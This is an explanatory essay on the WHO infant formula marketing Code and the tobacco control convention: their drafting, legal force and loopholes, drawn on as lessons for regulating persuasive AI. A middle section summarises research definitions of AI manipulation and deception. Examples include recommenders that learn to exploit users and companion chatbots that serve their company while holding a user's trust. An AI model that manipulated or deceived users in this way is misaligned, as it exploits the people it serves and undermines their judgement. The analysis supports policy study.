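# International marketing codes for infant formula and tobacco, and what they teach about governing persuasive AI

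## What the two marketing instruments are, and what persuasive AI means

The International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes and the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control are international instruments that limit how companies may promote a product. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, adopted the Code in 1981 and the convention in 2003. The Code deals mainly with infant formula and is a recommendation, so each government decides whether to turn it into law. The convention is a treaty and binds every state that joins it. Chatbots and other AI systems can now change what people believe, choose or buy, often in private conversation and often on a company's behalf. This raises the question of whether governments could agree on comparable limits for them.

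### Formula, tobacco and the harm they do

Infant formula is a manufactured milk, usually a powder, that parents mix with water and feed from a bottle. It is the main example of a breast-milk substitute, the Code's term for any food marketed as a partial or total replacement for breast milk. Formula feeds a baby adequately when it is prepared correctly with clean water. Many families in poor countries in the 1970s had no clean water, and formula mixed with dirty water carries infection to a baby who also lacks the protective substances in breast milk. Formula is also expensive, and parents who add extra water to make a tin last leave the baby full but undernourished. Switching to formula is hard to reverse because a mother's body makes milk in response to suckling, so her supply falls as the baby feeds more from the bottle. A free tin from the maternity ward can be enough to commit her to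 buying more.

By the end of the 1970s campaigners were boycotting Nestlé, the Swiss food company, over its formula marketing. According to EBSCO's *World Health Organization Adopts a Code on Breast-Milk Substitutes*, studies had by then shown that irresponsible promotion was putting infants in developing countries at risk. In the preamble to WHO's *International Code of Marketing of Breast-milk Substitutes* (1981), governments placed infant malnutrition among the wider problems of poverty, poor education and social injustice, and claimed only that improper marketing "can contribute" to it.

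They also acknowledged "a legitimate market for infant formula". Some babies need it because their mother has died, is too ill to breastfeed, or has too little milk. The preamble's wording is broader and covers mothers who breastfeed only partly or not at all, for any reason.

Some babies need formula, but tobacco has no comparable necessary use, and cigarettes harm people even when smoked as the manufacturer intended. In the preamble to the tobacco convention (WHO, 2003), the governments called the evidence that tobacco causes death, disease and disability unequivocal, noted the time lag before illness appears, and described cigarettes as "highly engineered so as to create and maintain dependence". The Code therefore aims to protect breastfeeding and ensure the proper use of substitutes where they are necessary, while the convention aims to reduce tobacco use itself "continually and substantially".

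### The Code and its legal status

The World Health Assembly, the yearly meeting of WHO's member states, adopted the Code on 21 May 1981 by 118 votes to 1, with the United States against and 3 abstentions. Under the Code's eleven articles, companies should not advertise breast-milk substitutes, feeding bottles or teats to the public, give mothers samples, or have sales staff seek contact with them. Health workers should not accept inducements to promote the products, and formula labels should state that breastfeeding is superior.

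Nearly every provision of the infant formula code uses the word "should". The drafters kept "shall" for reporting. Each member state shall inform WHO's Director-General every year of what it has done, and the Director-General shall report to the Assembly in even-numbered years.

The Code has no governing body of its own. Governments monitor its application, individually and collectively through WHO, and can ask WHO for help drafting legislation. Under Article 11.3, companies should also check their own marketing against the Code, regardless of what their government does. Courts can enforce this only if the country has written it into national law. By April 2020, 136 of WHO's then 194 member states had enacted laws to implement provisions of the Code, according to the National Academies' *Description of the International Code of Marketing of Breast-Milk Substitutes* (2024).

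The Assembly has kept adding to the Code through later resolutions. *International Code of Marketing of Breast-Milk Substitutes*, a guide from the campaign group International Baby Food Action Network (IBFAN), lists them up to May 2025, when the Assembly took up the digital marketing of formula. People in the field generally use "the Code" to mean the 1981 text together with these resolutions. IBFAN holds that the resolutions have the same status as the original, which means they are not legally binding either. It quotes a 1985 article by S. Shubber, who wrote that Assembly recommendations "carry moral or political weight" as the collective judgement of WHO's members.

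That membership has changed. The United States came to support the Code in 1994, when it endorsed a further resolution, but it left WHO on 22 January 2026, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). KFF's *The U.S. Government and the World Health Organization* puts the remaining membership at 193. Argentina has also given notice that it is leaving, though Health Policy Watch reported that the May 2026 Assembly declined to formally recognise its departure.

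### Recommendations, regulations and treaties

The Code is legally weak because the Assembly adopted it as a recommendation under Article 23 of the *Constitution of the World Health Organization* (1946). That article lets the Assembly make recommendations on any matter within WHO's competence, but members may choose not to follow them.

Article 19 lets the Assembly adopt treaties by a two-thirds vote, again on any matter within WHO's competence. A treaty binds a state only when that state accepts it through its own constitutional procedure, which in many countries means a vote in parliament. Article 20 requires every member to act on the question of acceptance within eighteen months, and a government that has not accepted by then must give the Director-General its reasons.

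A regulation, under Articles 21 and 22, falls between these. It binds every member by default, except those that notify WHO of a rejection or reservation in time. The Assembly can adopt regulations only on a short list of subjects, including the advertising and labelling of "biological, pharmaceutical and similar products" in international commerce. Some members of WHO's Executive Board, which prepares the Assembly's work, wanted the formula code to be a regulation. The Board settled on a recommendation because it thought a unanimous recommendation might persuade governments better than a regulation with less support, but the recommendation was not adopted unanimously either.

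WHO has seldom used its treaty power. The tobacco convention was the first agreement that states negotiated under Article 19, and according to PAHO (2025), WHO's regional office for the Americas, the second was the Pandemic Agreement of May 2025. The Pandemic Agreement has been adopted but is not yet in force. It cannot open for signature until governments finish an annex on sharing pathogens and the benefits from them, and the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD) reported that it will then need 60 ratifications. On 1 May 2026, WHO (2026) announced that the annex needed more time.

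### The tobacco convention

The tobacco convention moved faster than the Code. The Assembly adopted it on 21 May 2003, twenty-two years to the day after the Code, and it entered into force on 27 February 2005, ninety days after the fortieth state joined. It now has 183 parties, home to more than 90% of the world's population. Malawi, which joined in August 2023, is the latest on the secretariat's list, WHO FCTC's *Parties*. The European Commission's *Overview of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, updated in September 2026, lists the same total.

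The European Union is a party to the convention in its own right, alongside its member states. A state can join without belonging to WHO if it is a member of the United Nations. Signing does not make a state a party. Argentina signed in September 2003, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* shows no ratification.

The tobacco treaty states its parties' duties with the word "shall". Each party must ban all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship within five years of the treaty taking effect for it, as far as its constitution allows. Each must also protect its tobacco policies from the tobacco industry's commercial interests. Parties may go beyond these duties.

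The treaty is a framework convention, so it sets general duties and leaves much of the detail for later. The Conference of the Parties (COP), a regular meeting of the states that have joined, governs it. A secretariat supports the work and collects the parties' reports every two years. By March 2026 the parties had adopted eight sets of guidelines and one protocol, on the illicit tobacco trade (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Overview of Key WHO FCTC Articles and their Guidelines for Implementation*, 2026). The protocol is a separate treaty that only 72 states and organisations have joined.

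The guidelines' legal force is less clear. In *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, the WHO FCTC secretariat presents them as a way to help parties meet their obligations. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, an advocacy group, goes further, arguing that parties must take them into account because general treaty law requires states to perform their treaties in good faith.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

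Persuasive AI means AI systems, mostly chatbots, that change what people believe, choose or buy, whether or not their makers designed them to. Most such influence is harmless or welcome. *SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023), a framework for judging when influence is wrong, defines influence as one agent's action causing a change in another, which covers all human communication. It treats rational persuasion, where the better argument wins, as the standard case of acceptable influence.

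Manipulation is harder to define. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes it from persuasion and coercion by awareness and assent. Under its definitions, someone who knows about an attempt to influence them and meaningfully assents to it can be persuaded, someone who knows but does not assent faces coercion, and someone who is manipulated is to some degree unaware of the attempt. For example, a chatbot that openly argues that a user should change banks is using persuasion. If the new bank has paid for the advice and the chatbot presents it as neutral, the user has no reason to discount it, and most people would call that manipulation.

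Deception is usually defined as intentionally causing someone to hold a belief that the deceiver thinks is false. Carroll and colleagues class it as a special case of manipulation. A person can deceive without lying. In their example, someone who wants to keep a friend from taking a flight talks about recent plane crashes that really happened. Manipulation doesn't require a false belief, because flattery, fear and repetition can influence people without creating one.

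Carroll and colleagues sort the competing definitions of manipulation by four elements: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. Scholars disagree somewhat about all four.

An AI system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the score it is trained to maximise. For instance, a video service that rewards its recommender for viewing time creates an incentive to draw people into long series that they finish only because they have started. But a system may never act on such an incentive, and a system without one may still learn manipulative behaviour from the human writing in its training data, so incentives are a poor test of whether manipulation has occurred. They are still worth watching because developers can change them, and Carroll and colleagues expect them to produce a significant share of the manipulation that AI systems learn.

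Intent is the hardest part of defining manipulation. One school counts only intentional influence as manipulation. The philosopher Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator pursue some aim and be reckless about the means. Some definitions written for AI leave intent out. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a machine has intent if its behaviour can be understood as planning towards an objective, which avoids any claim about minds. There is no agreed way to measure intent, and the proposed tests often need access to a model's internal workings. But a definition without intent would include a system that behaved manipulatively once, by chance. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues add that most machine ethicists and policymakers hold the human designers or deployers responsible in any case.

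There is more agreement on covertness. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it, though it is unsettled what the user must be unaware of. Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues distinguish hiding the intention from hiding the means. A person may know that an app is designed to take up more of their time without knowing how it does so. They also list objections to influence that do not depend on secrecy, such as that it is too hard to resist.

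Harm is a difficult test for manipulation to apply. Making people opt out of organ donation, rather than opt in, greatly raises registrations by exploiting inertia, and many would call the result good. Showing harm also requires saying how the person would have turned out otherwise, but people's views shift anyway, and in politics any choice of baseline will be contentious. Classing all intentional influence as manipulation avoids this problem, but it would also include a maths tutor that sets exercises in a useful order.

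Graphic pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets are a borderline case of manipulation in public health. They give most smokers no new information and work by disgust or fear, yet Carroll and colleagues do not regard them as clearly manipulative.

The tobacco convention defines tobacco advertising by its "aim, effect or likely effect", so a regulator need not prove what a company meant. Manipulative AI interaction can be defined in a similar way, as influence by an AI system that works by deceiving users, exploiting a weakness or bypassing their judgement. A regulator would then not have to prove intent or harm, but would still have to decide what counts as a weakness and when judgement has been bypassed.

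### Why people compare them

The clearest link is commercial. Formula and cigarette companies earn more when they sell more, and a chatbot company may earn more when users stay longer, subscribe or buy what the chatbot recommends.

The influence also tends to be private and to reach people when they are vulnerable. Formula companies paid for "mothercraft nurses", who worked with new mothers in the health care system. Under Article 6.4 of the Code, health systems should not permit this. A companion chatbot, designed to act as a friend or partner over many conversations, can likewise have a lonely person's trust while serving the company that runs it. Outsiders can inspect a billboard much more easily than a message that a company has fitted to one person at one time of day.

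In its overview of the tobacco treaty, the WHO FCTC, the secretariat attributes the decision to negotiate it partly to trade liberalisation, foreign investment and cross-border advertising, problems that no government could handle well alone. Similarly, an AI company can serve users in most of the world from offices in a single country.

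## How the formula code and the tobacco treaty were negotiated

The World Health Assembly adopted the formula code in 1981, seven years after its first resolution on formula marketing. It adopted the tobacco convention in 2003, eight years after first asking whether a treaty was feasible. Campaigners outside government led the push for the formula code, while the tobacco treaty began mostly inside WHO, which tried to keep the tobacco companies out of the talks.

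### The campaign against formula marketing

Doctors objected to the promotion of formula long before governments did. Cicely Williams, a paediatrician, gave a talk called "Milk and Murder" to the Singapore Rotary Club in 1939, with the local head of Nestlé presiding. In August 1973 the *New Internationalist*, a British magazine, interviewed two specialists about bottle feeding in poor countries, and Nestlé invited journalists to its Swiss headquarters to hear its side. Mike Muller, who was writing for the British charity War on Want, accepted. War on Want published the resulting report, *The Baby Killer*, in early 1974.

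A group of 17 Swiss activists, the Arbeitsgruppe Dritte Welt (Third World Action Group), then published a German translation titled *Nestlé Kills Babies*. Nestlé sued them for libel and won. According to *The Build Up to the Nestlé Boycott*, a history from the breastfeeding campaign network WABA, the activists lost on a technicality and paid a nominal fine, and the judge strongly criticised Nestlé's marketing. This is the losing side's account of the verdict. The case still helped the campaign, because the activists had to gather affidavits, witnesses and studies from developing countries for their defence and publicised what they found.

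The Assembly passed its first resolution on the subject in 1974. Its members blamed the decline of breastfeeding on social and cultural factors, including the promotion of substitutes. They left action to individual countries, which they urged to review sales promotion and introduce advertising codes and laws "where necessary".

*Globalization, first-foods systems transformations and corporate power* (Baker, Russ and colleagues, 2021) dates the industry's organised response to 1975, when eight manufacturers led by Nestlé founded the International Council of Infant Food Industries. The council issued a voluntary code of ethics the same year.

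In the United States, churches and shareholders led the campaign. The Sisters of the Precious Blood, an order of nuns in Ohio, owned shares in the formula maker Bristol-Myers, and in 1976 they sued the company for misinforming shareholders about how it sold formula in poor countries. They lost, appealed, and settled when the company agreed to send out a report containing their evidence.

The boycott began on 4 July 1977 at a small institute attached to the University of Minnesota's Catholic centre. A new group, the Infant Formula Action Coalition (INFACT), coordinated it. The activists chose Nestlé because it was the largest seller. They put its share of the formula market in developing countries at 60%, according to *Action for Corporate Accountability*, the Minnesota Historical Society's guide to the campaign's archive, though *Time* magazine put it at half. Canadian, Australian and New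 Zealand groups joined in 1978, and British, Swedish and German ones in 1980. The boycott was still running when the Assembly voted on the Code, and ended when Nestlé settled in 1984.

On 23 May 1978 Senator Edward Kennedy held a hearing on formula marketing in developing countries. He asked whether anyone could use formula safely in places without the clean water, money and literate parents it requires. Oswaldo Ballarin, the president of Nestlé Brazil, replied that the campaign was "an indirect attack on the free world's economic system" with a worldwide church organisation at the forefront, and the room laughed. Baby Milk Action's *US Senate Hearings, Infant formula in Developing countries, 23rd May 1978* credits the hearing with helping to bring about the Code. It may well have helped, but the Assembly was already acting on formula marketing. That same month it recommended that governments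 regulate "inappropriate sales promotion" of foods that replace breast milk, and later that year WHO and UNICEF, the UN children's fund, announced a joint meeting.

### The 1979 meeting and the drafts

About 150 people attended the joint WHO/UNICEF meeting in Geneva from 9 to 12 October 1979, including government officials, scientists, campaigners and formula company representatives. In *The Infant Food Industry as a Partner in Health* (2021), the meeting's chair recalls that WHO had never before brought such different groups together as equals.

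The participants agreed by consensus that there should be an international marketing code, which both exporting and importing countries should support and all manufacturers should observe. They also recommended ending free samples and advertising to the public. The campaigners at the meeting formed IBFAN, which still monitors the companies.

By WABA's account, Nestlé and three American manufacturers withdrew their agreement within four months, at a hearing of a US House of Representatives committee that Nestlé attended only under threat of subpoena. But WHO still treated the points agreed in October 1979 as the minimum content of every later draft, so the companies spent a year trying to weaken terms they had helped to set.

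In May 1980 the Assembly unanimously endorsed the meeting's recommendations and asked WHO's Director-General to draft a code "in close consultation with Member States and with all other parties concerned". WHO and UNICEF held two rounds of meetings that year, in February and March and again in August and September, and asked governments and the 1979 participants to comment on successive drafts. According to Baker and colleagues, the industry council and sympathetic governments lobbied throughout to weaken the code's legal status, scope and wording. Other governments were willing to leave the matter to WHO. In late 1979, for example, the British prime minister declined to set up a committee on British sales of powdered baby milk to developing countries and pointed to the international talks (Hansard, *Baby milk overseas sales*).

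The fourth draft went to WHO's Executive Board in January 1981. Several members wanted to strengthen it but held back, because amendments might have delayed adoption and they thought the situation in developing countries was too serious to wait. They described the draft as the minimum acceptable and expected to revise it early. The resolution invited the Director-General to propose changes after a first progress report in 1983.

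### Why the drafters settled for a recommendation

In 1980 the World Health Assembly left the code's legal form open and asked for an outline of what each option would imply. Members of the WHO Executive Board agreed on the need for a code and on its content, but disagreed over whether it should be binding. The day before the vote, Torbjørn Mork, Norway's health director, told the Assembly that the Board had looked for the form more likely to improve infant health and was counting on unanimous support. In exchange for a non-binding code, future Assemblies would review compliance and take any measures they thought necessary.

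A regulation would certainly have met resistance. Multinational Monitor's *Infant Formula Manufacturers Urge Rejection of U.N. Code* (1981) reports that Neil Boyer, a State Department official, said in April 1981 that there was no doubt the United States would vote against one. He spoke three months after the Board's decision, so his statement cannot have prompted it, but it suggests that the Board read the politics correctly.

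It is less clear that a regulation would have been worse. The United States could have opted out, but a regulation would have bound governments that had no strong objection but never got round to passing a law. However, opponents could have argued that formula, as a food, fell outside the short list of subjects on which the Assembly can adopt regulations.

### The American vote

The United States had supported the 1980 resolution. American officials at first found the draft code acceptable too, according to *The Battle of the Bottle*, Andersen's report on the vote in *Time*. Then Ronald Reagan took office in January 1981, and the three American formula makers, Abbott, Bristol-Myers and American Home Products, began a joint lobbying campaign with the Grocery Manufacturers of America. In March the companies called the draft "a set of highly specific and restrictive rules" that would virtually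 eliminate legitimate competition. An interagency task force recommended that the United States quietly abstain, but days before the ballot the White House ordered a vote against the code.

The administration's main public objection was constitutional. Elliott Abrams, the assistant secretary of state responsible, said that the United States could not adopt the advertising limits at home and so could not recommend them to others. Richard Schweiker, the health secretary, said that the code would conflict with antitrust law and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. These were poor reasons to vote against a recommendation. Under Article 11.1, each government should act as appropriate to its own "social and legislative framework", so the United States was free to omit whatever its courts would strike down. In their statement to the Assembly, American diplomats argued that this flexibility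 did not overcome the overall effect of a rigid set of rules.

They also called WHO's involvement in commercial codes "a central basis" for the vote, which was the more serious objection. According to Richter's *Codes in Context* (2002), a UN commission had made a general code of conduct for multinational companies one of its priorities in 1976, and UN bodies were considering some 30 codes and guidelines during the decade. A week before the vote, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, published *The Infant Formula Controversy* (1981), which warned of a "dangerous" precedent and predicted that WHO might later upgrade the recommendation. It also wrongly claimed that the code would be technically binding on every member state.

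An earlier draft of the American statement, dated 13 May, made a broader case. It defended the freedom to advertise any lawful product truthfully, but the State Department cut that argument, according to *Infant Formula*, an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*.

Opponents also disputed the evidence. WHO researchers had interviewed nearly 23,000 mothers in nine countries between 1975 and 1978. Almost all the poor mothers breastfed from birth, and those who never breastfed most often said they had too little milk. None cited information from formula companies as a reason. Heavy advertising and hospital samples were common in both Nigeria and the Philippines, yet every better-off Nigerian mother in the study had breastfed, compared with 68% of better-off Filipino mothers.

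Reason took this as proof that marketing did not matter, but the study does not support that conclusion. People are poor judges of how advertising affected them, and interviewees would not have described a nurse's advice or a free tin on the ward as advertising. The researchers said they had not set out to measure the link in any depth, which also weakens their remark that breastfeeding was rarer where advertising was heavy. The critics had a stronger case against the campaign's best-known figure, a million infant deaths a year. Campaigners derived it from an estimate of ten million serious cases of illness by the doctor Derrick Jelliffe, who called his estimate "symbolic". The figure of a million deaths still appeared in a House resolution supporting the Code.

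The United States cast the only vote against the Code on 21 May 1981. The three abstainers were Argentina, Japan and South Korea, according to a footnote to the World Health Organization's *Assembly Resolution on a Code of Marketing of Breastmilk Substitutes* (1981). Two senior American officials resigned over the vote. The House declared its "dismay" and the Senate its "concern". Switzerland, the home of Nestlé, neither voted against nor abstained, although Nestlé sold far more formula in poor countries than the three American companies together. American opposition had less to do with export earnings than with advertising at home and fear of further UN rules on business.

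### From a study to a framework convention

Tobacco had been on WHO's agenda since 1970, but for two decades its staff mostly studied the health effects and advised governments. Meanwhile the companies merged into a few multinationals and expanded in developing countries and Eastern Europe. In 1995 the World Health Assembly asked for a study of whether a treaty was feasible. Legal experts prepared the study, and in 1996 the Assembly chose a framework convention.

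The model for the tobacco treaty came from environmental law. To protect the ozone layer, states had agreed a general convention in 1985 and a protocol with binding limits two years later. The law professor Gian Luca Burci explains in a history of the WHO FCTC that the Assembly borrowed this design as a compromise, because it wanted a binding instrument but expected states with large tobacco interests to refuse strict duties at the outset. The tobacco planners kept the binding force that the formula drafters had given up to win unanimity, and left the detailed duties for later.

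A government could adopt most of the measures under discussion, such as packet warnings and smoke-free buildings, without a treaty. Burci gives two reasons for having one anyway. Companies would find it harder to attack agreed international benchmarks country by country, and health ministries could cite a treaty obligation in arguments with their own governments' finance and trade ministries.

The idea of a tobacco treaty had opponents from the start. *Tobacco industry attempts to influence and use the German government*, by Grüning, Weishaar and colleagues, examines internal company documents released through American lawsuits. According to industry accounts in those documents, Germany, Britain, Denmark, the Netherlands and New Zealand voted against a framework convention in 1996. The project gained momentum in 1998, when Gro Harlem Brundtland became WHO's Director-General and made tobacco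 one of her main priorities. In 1999 the World Bank reported that tobacco control could both reduce smoking and raise government revenue, which undercut the main economic objection.

Many delegates were health officials who had never negotiated a treaty, so the Assembly set up a working group to identify the main issues before negotiations began. The group met in October 1999 and March 2000 and produced a draft. After these meetings, some delegates expected to negotiate several protocols alongside the convention, but the Assembly told them to concentrate on the convention. The later protocol on smuggling seemed an easy one to start with, but it took almost four years to negotiate.

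### The bargaining, 2000 to 2003

WHO held public hearings on the tobacco treaty in October 2000, with more than 500 written submissions, and the first of six negotiating sessions opened the same month. About 170 states took part in at least one session. After four sessions they had a long draft with almost no agreed provisions. Burci blames this partly on the health officials, who refused to dilute measures they thought essential and so gave reluctant governments an excuse to propose weak alternatives. Regional blocs made the talks more rigid, as African states and the European Union arrived with firm common positions that left little room for trades. Earlier researchers nonetheless credited the convention's strengths to the leadership of developing countries, and African and South-East Asian governments were prominent in pressing for a strong text.

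Germany, Japan and the United States sought a weaker tobacco treaty. Germany argued for a broad, general text that as many states as possible could accept, asked for studies of the economic damage, and called a complete advertising ban unconstitutional. The documents indicate that it also persuaded other European governments to exclude tax and agriculture from the EU's negotiating mandate in 1999. Japan, whose government was the largest shareholder in Japan Tobacco, worked to insert optional language. At the WHO hearings, an advertising trade body claimed that all 50 national constitutions in one study guaranteed free expression, but the study found that only Sweden's protected commercial speech.

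Grüning and colleagues conclude that the tobacco industry shaped the German position and then used it to influence other countries. The documents show close contact between the companies' trade association and the ministries. The researchers acknowledge that the documents are weaker evidence of the industry's influence, because company staff had reason to exaggerate their success, minutes of the negotiations were not public, and Germany had resisted tobacco control for years.

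The chair broke the deadlock by writing a single compromise text, issued in June 2002, which became the only basis for the last two sessions. The health officials gave up a great deal in them:

- They dropped the unconditional ban on advertising. The final article excuses a state whose constitution does not allow a full ban, and only with that exception did Germany agree to the treaty.
- Many countries wanted the treaty to put health above trade. They settled for a clause encouraging parties to adopt stronger measures consistent with international law.
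- Tobacco-growing countries asked for guaranteed money to help farmers change crops. Rich countries refused, and the article on alternative livelihoods contains no such guarantee.
- A plan to make companies liable across borders shrank to a duty to share information and legal assistance.

The growers had won one point early on, when negotiators agreed to concentrate on reducing demand for tobacco. In return for these concessions, supporters of a strong treaty held out for Article 30, which forbids reservations. A reservation lets a state join a treaty while exempting itself from part of it. The United States argued unsuccessfully that it could not get the treaty through its legislature without reservations. The World Health Assembly adopted the treaty by consensus in May 2003.

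### Why the United States signed but did not ratify

The United States signed the tobacco treaty in May 2004, but neither George W. Bush nor Barack Obama sent it to the Senate, where ratification requires the consent of two-thirds. Signing committed the country to little, and refusing would have isolated it, as its vote against the formula code had in 1981.

The reasons the United States signed the treaty but did not ratify it are partly a matter of inference. American negotiators themselves cited its ban on reservations. The First Amendment ruled out a full advertising ban, but the treaty already made an exception for constitutional limits, so free speech alone does not explain the outcome. Senators from tobacco-growing states could have made up much of the one-third of the Senate needed to block ratification. The Senate is also slow to approve treaties in general. The United States signed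 the Convention on the Rights of the Child in 1995 and has not ratified that either.

Even after endorsing the Code, the United States put none of its provisions into law, according to *Historical-qualitative analysis of breastfeeding trends in three OECD countries*.

### What made agreement possible

In *Codes of conduct for transnational corporations* (1986), the political scientist Kathryn Sikkink studied why the formula code succeeded when so many plans for regulating multinationals did not. The favourable conditions she identifies include a high level of agreed knowledge, effective strategies by campaign groups, and an industry susceptible to pressure.

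Everyone negotiating the formula code, including the companies, accepted that breast milk was better and that formula mixed with dirty water was dangerous, but nobody had measured how much marketing changed what mothers did. The tobacco treaty's negotiators had far stronger scientific evidence that tobacco was harmful, and they disagreed over jobs, taxes and trade. The formula case suggests that governments will agree to restrict marketing before anyone has established how much it affects behavior, provided the harm is plain and the victims are infants.

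Organised pressure mattered in both negotiations. Formula campaigners had a consumer boycott of one vulnerable company. The tobacco talks had no comparable boycott and depended more on WHO's leadership, the World Bank's report and an alliance of campaign groups that published a daily bulletin during the sessions. Burci calls Brundtland's leadership decisive. Both instruments needed WHO as host, because its constitution provided an existing procedure and a yearly meeting at which governments had to vote.

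Company access is harder to judge. The formula makers took part openly in 1979, and their consent gave the drafters a minimum that later lobbying could not easily remove. WHO was determined to exclude tobacco companies, but their arguments still reached the negotiations. A former Imperial Tobacco employee attended the working group and the first four negotiating sessions representing the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which sets technical standards. Companies also had friendly governments at the talks. Tobacco Tactics' *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a guide by tobacco-control researchers, cites consultants who advised Philip Morris that stopping the treaty was unrealistic and that it should work on the wording through such governments.

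Both the formula code and the tobacco treaty were adopted despite opposition from the companies' home states, but that opposition weakened the treaty more. In 1981 the United States was outvoted, and the Code was adopted as drafted. The tobacco negotiators wanted the reluctant states to join the treaty, so they made concessions on its wording. This worked with Germany and Japan, which both ratified in 2004, but the United States still stayed out.

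None of this is strong evidence about causes. Sikkink studied one case, much of the record comes from people who took part, and both negotiations succeeded. The closest thing to a comparison group is Richter's list of planned UN codes, few of which governments adopted. Governments abandoned the general code for multinationals in 1992 after years of American opposition. The codes they did adopt, on pesticides and medicine promotion among others, covered particular products or practices, and Richter believes that governments would have dropped even these without constant pressure from citizen networks.

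## What the instruments restrict, and how marketing moved outside their wording

The Code and the tobacco convention both restrict advertising to the public in broad terms. Companies have found it easier to work around the narrower parts of the wording, above all the definition of the restricted product.

### The Code's rules for companies

In the 1981 text that WHO published, "marketing" covers advertising and selling, but also public relations and "information services". The rules apply to breast-milk substitutes, feeding bottles and teats, and go into some detail:

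- The ban on advertising to the general public extends to any other form of promotion. In shops this rules out special displays, discount coupons, tie-in sales and similar devices, though a company may keep its prices low permanently.
- The ban on free samples covers pregnant women and family members as well as mothers. Health workers should not pass samples on, and should receive them only for professional evaluation or research at an institution.
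- The ban on inducements to health workers covers gifts as well as money, and includes their families.
- Marketing staff should not seek even indirect contact with pregnant women or mothers, teach them about feeding as part of their job, or earn bonuses on formula sales.
- Besides stating that breastfeeding is superior, formula labels should tell parents to use the product only on a health worker's advice, explain how to prepare it and warn of the dangers of getting this wrong. They should not show babies, idealise formula or use words such as "humanized".

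Some gaps are plain from the 1981 text itself. It does not forbid a company to pay for a doctor's conference, study tour or research grant, and only calls for both sides to disclose the payment to the doctor's institution. A company may also put its name and logo on educational materials it donates to the health system at the authorities' request, provided it does not mention a particular product. This condition does little to prevent promotion if the company's name is also on the formula tin.

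### Toddler milks and shared branding

The Code's advertising ban covers only products within its scope. The 1981 text defines infant formula as a food for babies up to "between four and six months" old, and it covers other foods only if companies present them as a replacement for breast milk. Torbjørn Mork went further when he introduced the draft to the Assembly, telling delegates that food given after those first months "can no longer be considered as a replacement for breast milk". Newspaper reports had left some uncertainty about the Code's scope, and he wanted to assure governments that it would not restrict the advertising of ordinary baby food.

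Companies now sell follow-up formula, for babies from about six months, and toddler milk or "growing-up milk", usually for children over one. They promote both widely, in packaging and labels that resemble those of their infant formula. This is called cross-promotion, because an advertisement for the toddler milk also promotes the infant formula that the company is not allowed to advertise. Researchers have found that the resemblance confuses buyers, which can be dangerous if a parent gives a young baby a milk made for an older child.

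The claim that toddler milk does not replace breast milk depends on how long breastfeeding is supposed to last. WHO's *Restricting digital marketing* (2023) describes the Code as protecting breastfeeding for 24 months or beyond. On that view, milk for an eighteen-month-old can displace breast milk however it is labelled.

WHO's secretariat tried to close the gap with guidance in 2016. The guidance brought follow-up and toddler milks within the Code and set conditions on promoting other food and drink for children up to the age of three. According to the World Health Assembly's *Maternal, infant and young child nutrition* (2016), it was meant to protect breastfeeding and help prevent obesity and chronic disease. The manual to WHO's *Guidance on ending the inappropriate promotion of foods* has a separate part on avoiding cross-promotion.

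The World Health Assembly (2016) adopted a resolution on the guidance and asked for progress reports in 2018 and 2020. Like the Code, the resolution left it to governments to put the new scope into law. In 2025 the Assembly recorded that formula marketing and the inappropriate promotion of baby foods "continue to significantly undermine progress" in infant feeding.

The guidance still relies partly on how companies describe their products, because it defines foods for young children as those "specifically marketed as suitable" for ages 6 to 36 months. If a company sold a similar powder in matching tins for children over three, or for the whole family, the product would fall outside the definition. A regulator would then have to rely on the rule against cross-promotion.

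### The tobacco ban and its constitutional exception

The *Council Decision of 2 June 2004* (Council of the European Union, 2004), the European Union's decision to join the tobacco treaty, includes the treaty's text. The treaty's advertising ban, in Article 13, is broad. Advertising and promotion include any "commercial communication, recommendation or action" that promotes tobacco, directly or indirectly. Sponsorship includes any contribution to an event, activity or person, so paying a racing driver counts even if the driver never mentions cigarettes.

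A party whose constitution or constitutional principles rule out a full ban must restrict all tobacco advertising instead. At a minimum, it must prohibit misleading advertising, require health warnings on the rest, restrict incentives to buy such as discounts, and make companies report their advertising spending to the authorities. Within five years, it must also restrict advertising on radio, on television, in print and, as appropriate, on the internet.

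WHO's *Guidelines for implementation article 13* (2024) reprints the guidelines on Article 13 that the Conference of the Parties adopted in 2008, along with a newer set. Under the 2008 guidelines, a state with a constitutional obstacle should make its restrictions "as comprehensive as possible". But they also let each country decide, through its constitutional system, how to accommodate its principles, so a government that prefers a partial ban can rely on a disputed reading of its constitution.

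According to the guidelines, banning only some kinds of advertising does little because tobacco companies "inevitably" move their spending to the others. WHO (2019) adds that the industry fights advertising laws mainly by arguing against comprehensive bans, so that it can keep selling through shops, targeted promotions and sponsorship.

### "Light" cigarettes, shop displays and borrowed brands

For decades, tobacco companies used words such as "light" and "mild" to suggest that a cigarette was less harmful. Article 11 of the treaty, on packaging, requires parties to prevent any term or sign that creates this false impression, and gives "low tar", "light", "ultra-light" and "mild" as examples. The 2008 guidelines added "extra" and "ultra", and colour, which can convey the same message without words.

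Companies replaced the banned words with colours, other branding and terms such as "organic" and "clean", according to WHO's information sheet *Manipulation and marketing strategies used by tobacco and nicotine industries* (2025). When governments banned menthol flavouring, companies sold some cigarettes without menthol in the bright green and blue packets that smokers associate with it, and one slogan was "the non-menthol for menthol smokers". The guidelines recommend only that parties consider plain packaging, a more thorough solution that removes logos and colours and leaves the brand name in a prescribed type.

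Display at the till is a harder case, because shops have to keep the packets somewhere. WHO's guidelines treat the display itself as advertising, on the grounds that it prompts impulse purchases, makes smoking seem socially acceptable and makes quitting harder. They recommend that shops keep the packets out of sight and offer only a written list of products and prices. They also call for a ban on vending machines, whose mere presence they regard as promotion.

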